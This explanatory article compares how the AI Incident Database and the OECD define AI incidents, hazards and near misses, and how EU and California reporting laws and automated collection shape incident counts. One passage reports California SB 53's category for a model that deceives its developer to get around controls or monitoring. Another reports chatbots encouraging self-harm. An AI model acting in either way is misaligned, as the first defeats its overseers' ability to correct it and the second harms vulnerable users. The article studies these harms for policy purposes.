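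That makes the question answerable, but two careful editors may still answer it differently. The *Lessons for Editors* paper reports that CSET's annotators continued to disagree after repeated improvements to their definitions and examples, partly because they had different cultural and personal experiences. The AIID has only two incident editors, which should make its decisions more consistent but also makes them depend heavily on what those two people consider harmful.

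## How does the definition differ from the OECD's, and does it matter?

The AIID's editors needed a definition for sorting news articles, while the OECD wanted one that governments could build into reporting rules. They agree on most of what is worth recording but disagree about near misses and violations of rights, so a law based on one definition would cover different events than one based on the other. But the definitions explain little of the gap between their totals, which comes mainly from how each organisation collects its records.

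In the OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, published in May 2024, Karine Perset and Luis Aranda define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four classes of harm:

- injury or other harm to health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
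- harm to property, communities or the environment

These classes are broader than they look. Perset and Aranda put disinformation and reputational damage under rights, and financial loss under property. Election interference counts as harm to infrastructure in some countries and harm to a community in others.

The OECD defines an AI hazard as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. An incident is "serious" if it involves a death or serious harm in one of the four classes, and a serious incident is a "disaster" if it disrupts a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope. A "serious hazard" could plausibly lead to a serious incident or a disaster. Each country may decide what "serious" means.

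### How the two definitions grew apart

AIID staff helped write the OECD's definitions. According to the Digital Safety Research Institute, McGregor and Kevin Paeth served as experts on the 2024 paper and drew on their work on the database. The AIID also took part in OECD workshops in July and August 2022 and used those discussions in its own definitions that year.

The OECD's early wording was close to the AIID's. In *Stocktaking for the Development of an AI Incident Definition*, the OECD (2023) provisionally defined an incident as an event in which an AI system "[allegedly]" caused harm to people, property or the environment, including by infringing human rights. The brackets are in the original, presumably because the experts had not decided whether to keep the word, and the 2024 definition omits it.

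The 2023 report also treated near misses as a separate category and used self-driving cars to explain it. A car on sale with known defects is a hazard. If the car fails to stop at a junction but hurts nobody, that is a near miss, and if it hurts somebody, it is an incident. In 2024, Perset and Aranda put near misses under hazards, so "hazard" now covers both a defective car on sale and a car's failure to stop that hurts nobody.

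### The main differences

The AIID and the OECD define a near miss in much the same way, but the AIID classifies it as an incident and the OECD classifies it as a hazard. In the OECD's 2023 report, a near miss is an event where circumstances, rather than safety measures, prevented the harm. The AIID similarly requires that something independent of the system prevented it.

Unlike the OECD's definition, the AIID's covers alleged harm, partly because the two definitions serve different purposes. A regulator enforcing a reporting rule eventually has to establish whether harm occurred, whereas an editor working from a news article often knows only that somebody says it did. However, the OECD also applies its definition to news articles, through its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), and does not verify what they report, so in practice AIM records allegations too.

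The AIID's list of harms is shorter, though few events would count as harmful under only one of the lists. More importantly, the OECD treats a breach of certain laws as a harm even without evidence that anyone ended up worse off. Participants in the 2022 workshops disagreed about this. Several wanted the definition to refer to human rights, while others warned that it can be hard to show tangible harm from a violation.

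The OECD's definition also includes a "circumstance", whereas AIID editors need a bounded event. If a lender's software discriminated for years, the OECD could call the situation an incident even if nobody could identify a particular decision.

The AIID has no severity levels of its own, so a wrongful account suspension and a fatal crash are both recorded as incidents. Outside groups have contributed taxonomies that grade harm, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that nobody had applied any of them to the full database.

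Finally, the OECD explicitly includes harm done while a company is still developing a system. Perset and Aranda's example is training a model on proprietary information, which could infringe copyright. Atherton and McGregor tell AIID editors that collecting training data is not enough to make an event an AI incident, because the AI itself must help cause the harm.

### Four cases

The table applies both definitions to four cases. "Inferred" means the classification follows from the published rules but has not been checked against a record of the case.

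| Case | AIID | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's self-driving cars run red lights without hurting anyone | Incident (inferred) | Hazard (inferred) |
| Researchers demonstrate a vulnerability in a laboratory | Issue (stated in the guide) | Hazard (inferred) |
| Israeli forces use facial recognition at checkpoints, with no known misidentification | Issue (inferred from the 2022 paper) | Incident if the cameras violate rights, otherwise hazard (inferred) |
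| A company trains a model on copyrighted work without permission | Incident (existing records) | Incident (AIM entries) |

The Uber case shows the disagreement about near misses most clearly. AIID editors ordinarily treat an unsafe manoeuvre by a self-driving car as an incident, but the OECD used a car failing to stop at a junction as its example of a near miss. Running a red light is illegal, but the OECD's third class does not include traffic law.

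The two definitions differ on the laboratory demonstration only in the name of the category they put it in. But AIM labelled an unexploited flaw in ChatGPT an incident, so it does not always follow the OECD's definition.

Under the OECD's definition, the checkpoint case depends on whether scanning people's faces violates their rights, which people may still dispute but a court could decide. If it does, using the cameras is an incident even if the software never misidentifies anybody.

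#### What editors have done about copyright

The AIID's guide seems to exclude most copyright cases, but the database's editors have recorded several. Incident 555, *OpenAI's Training Data for LLMs Allegedly Comprised of Copyrighted Books*, is based on a lawsuit by two authors. Incident 996 is about Meta's alleged use of Books3, a collection of pirated books, and Incident 997 is about similar accusations against Meta and OpenAI.

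A more recent record in the AI Incident Database, Incident 1657 (*Anthropic Allegedly Copied Copyrighted Song Lyrics Without Permission to Train Claude*), is easier to reconcile with the guide. Music publishers also allege that Claude reproduced protected lyrics in its answers, which would mean the AI system itself did some of the copying. The description of Incident 555 mentions only the training data, so it, like some other old records, would be harder to justify under the current rules.

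AIM also has an entry on a music publishers' lawsuit, the OECD's *Music Publishers Sue Anthropic Over AI Training With Copyrighted Songs* (2026). Its machine-written explanation presents the lawsuit and the described training as facts that "confirm that harm has occurred". A lawsuit cannot confirm harm, and Anthropic denies infringement and argues that its training was fair use, which the AIID's record mentions. The word "alleged" helps to prevent this kind of mistake, though the OECD warns that AIM's entries do not represent its official views.

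### Should a near miss count as an incident?

The main reason to treat near misses as incidents is that engineers can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. Whether a car that runs a red light hits anyone depends on who is crossing, but the fault and the repair are the same either way. Participants in the OECD's workshops agreed that it was important to capture near misses.

The AIID's usage is also closer than the OECD's to that of other safety fields. The OECD itself found in 2023 that technical standards usually apply "incident" to unplanned events that could cause harm, whether or not they do. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) also includes near misses in its working definition, partly for consistency with the safety literature. It notes that no definition was generally accepted as of July 2025.

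On the other side, readers who see that a database holds 1,000 incidents will probably assume that 1,000 harmful things happened. Near misses are also harder to identify, because an editor has to judge what would have happened with worse luck, and companies may be reluctant to disclose them. Some workshop participants feared that mandatory reporting would discourage companies from volunteering information, leaving near misses unrecorded. A separate tier would let a government require reports of actual harm while keeping reports of near misses voluntary.

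There are good reasons to separate near misses from harms, but the OECD's two tiers don't do it well. Anyone who filters AIM for hazards gets reports of cars that nearly hit someone mixed with warnings about what AI might do. The AIID groups near misses with injuries and deaths. The three tiers in the OECD's 2023 report would have avoided both problems.

### What the laws require

The choice matters more in law, where it can decide whether a company has to report an event at all. Under the EU AI Act, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, a "serious incident" is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

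- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Companies have 15 days to report in most cases, 10 days after a death, and 2 days after a serious disruption of infrastructure.

The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers only harm that has actually happened, so it excludes cases where an AI system nearly kills someone. According to the OECD's 2023 report, the European Commission's 2021 draft also covered incidents that "might have led or might lead" to serious harm. The final Act does not contain those words, but EU law on medical devices does, so a device that nearly kills a patient can be a serious incident under that law.

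California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced models and uses the term "critical safety incident". Three of its four types require actual harm:

- death or injury resulting from unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or from someone altering or stealing them
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- death or injury caused by loss of control of a model

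The fourth type does not require actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

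The OECD would presumably class such deception as a hazard if it did no harm. AIID editors might treat it as an issue, especially if the developer's own monitoring caught it. But California's legislators put it in the same category as deaths, so an event ranked below an incident can still matter a great deal to a regulator.

Neither law defines the general term "incident", so what a company must report doesn't depend on the AIID's definition or the OECD's. California's SB 53 became law in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which adopts California's definition, takes effect in January 2027. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports as of May 2026. It also points out that EU authorities have no mandate to pool or publish the reports they receive, and that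 California does not require public disclosure. The new laws may therefore add little to the public databases.

### The OECD's reporting form

The OECD has also tried to standardise what people record about an incident. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) collects 88 possible criteria from four sources: the AIID, AIM, an OECD scheme for classifying AI systems, and the OECD's portal for product recalls. It keeps 29 of them. Ten appeared in at least three of the sources, and the other 19 were added to fill gaps.

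Seven criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and the type of harm. The date and the name of the system are optional. This makes the form easier to fill in, but if two reports both leave out the date, it will be difficult to tell whether they describe the same event.

The plan was to test the form by letting the public submit reports to AIM. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which sets out the method AIM has used since November 2024, says that submission process is still under development. It also repeats the May 2024 definitions unchanged.

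### How collection shapes the counts

AIM uses software for the work that AIID editors do by hand. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. AIM takes the groups that mention AI-related concepts. One language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then classify each article, and if most of an event's articles get a different label from the event, AIM changes the event's label to match. Another model writes the title and summary.

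About 1,000 groups of articles go through this process each day. The OECD gives two figures for how many incidents and hazards result, around 10 a day in one place and 30 in another.

Mengesha and colleagues, including McGregor, compared the two databases in 2026. The AIID held 1,460 incidents, while AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The treatment of near misses does not explain why AIM had about six times as many incidents. The AIID counts near misses as incidents and the OECD does not, so that difference alone would give the AIID the higher count.

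Part of the reason is that AIM counts some stories more than once. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD acknowledges that later articles are likely to end up as separate events. Lawsuits and settlements usually come much later. For example, the OECD's *Anthropic Secretly Scanned Millions of Books for AI Training* (January 2026) and *Anthropic's Destructive Book Digitization for AI Training* (July 2026) appear to describe the same scanning project and the same $1.5 billion settlement.

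AIM also picks up articles about general patterns. Mengesha and colleagues searched a filtered set of US entries from AIM for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They found 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, 1 case remained for 2024 and 3 for 2025.

The AIID had 2 matches for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Both of the 2024 records and six of the 2025 ones described individual cases, so the smaller database seems to have held more of them, although the researchers did not search the two databases in exactly the same way. But the AIID's 2025 matches also included three records about safety tests and three that combined many cases. The researchers' software estimated that the 12 records for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all from two of the combined records.

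Both databases also miss many incidents. Before an editor or a language model can apply a definition, somebody has to notice the harm, realise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database then has to find the report. Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The victims may never learn why they were refused credit, and journalists may never write about it. Changing the definition would not bring this case into either database.

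#### Counts and risk

Incident counts can rise because AI is becoming more dangerous, because more people are using it, or because journalists are paying more attention. The OECD's *AI Incidents* describes the available data as showing "an exponential increase in AI incidents", but those data are not enough to distinguish the three explanations. Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present AIID counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure, such as miles driven or conversations held, and account for gaps in coverage. They add that a lack of records does not show that a country or industry has had no incidents.

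The chatbot study shows how misleading the counts can be. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm in 2024 and about 12 million in 2025. They estimated that the chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of these in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, so the share that went badly fell from about 60% to 33% even though the total rose. Over the same period, the number of matching AIM entries rose almost tenfold.

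These estimates are rough because the researchers applied figures that OpenAI published about ChatGPT to every other chatbot. Their model gave a probability of only 59% that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen.
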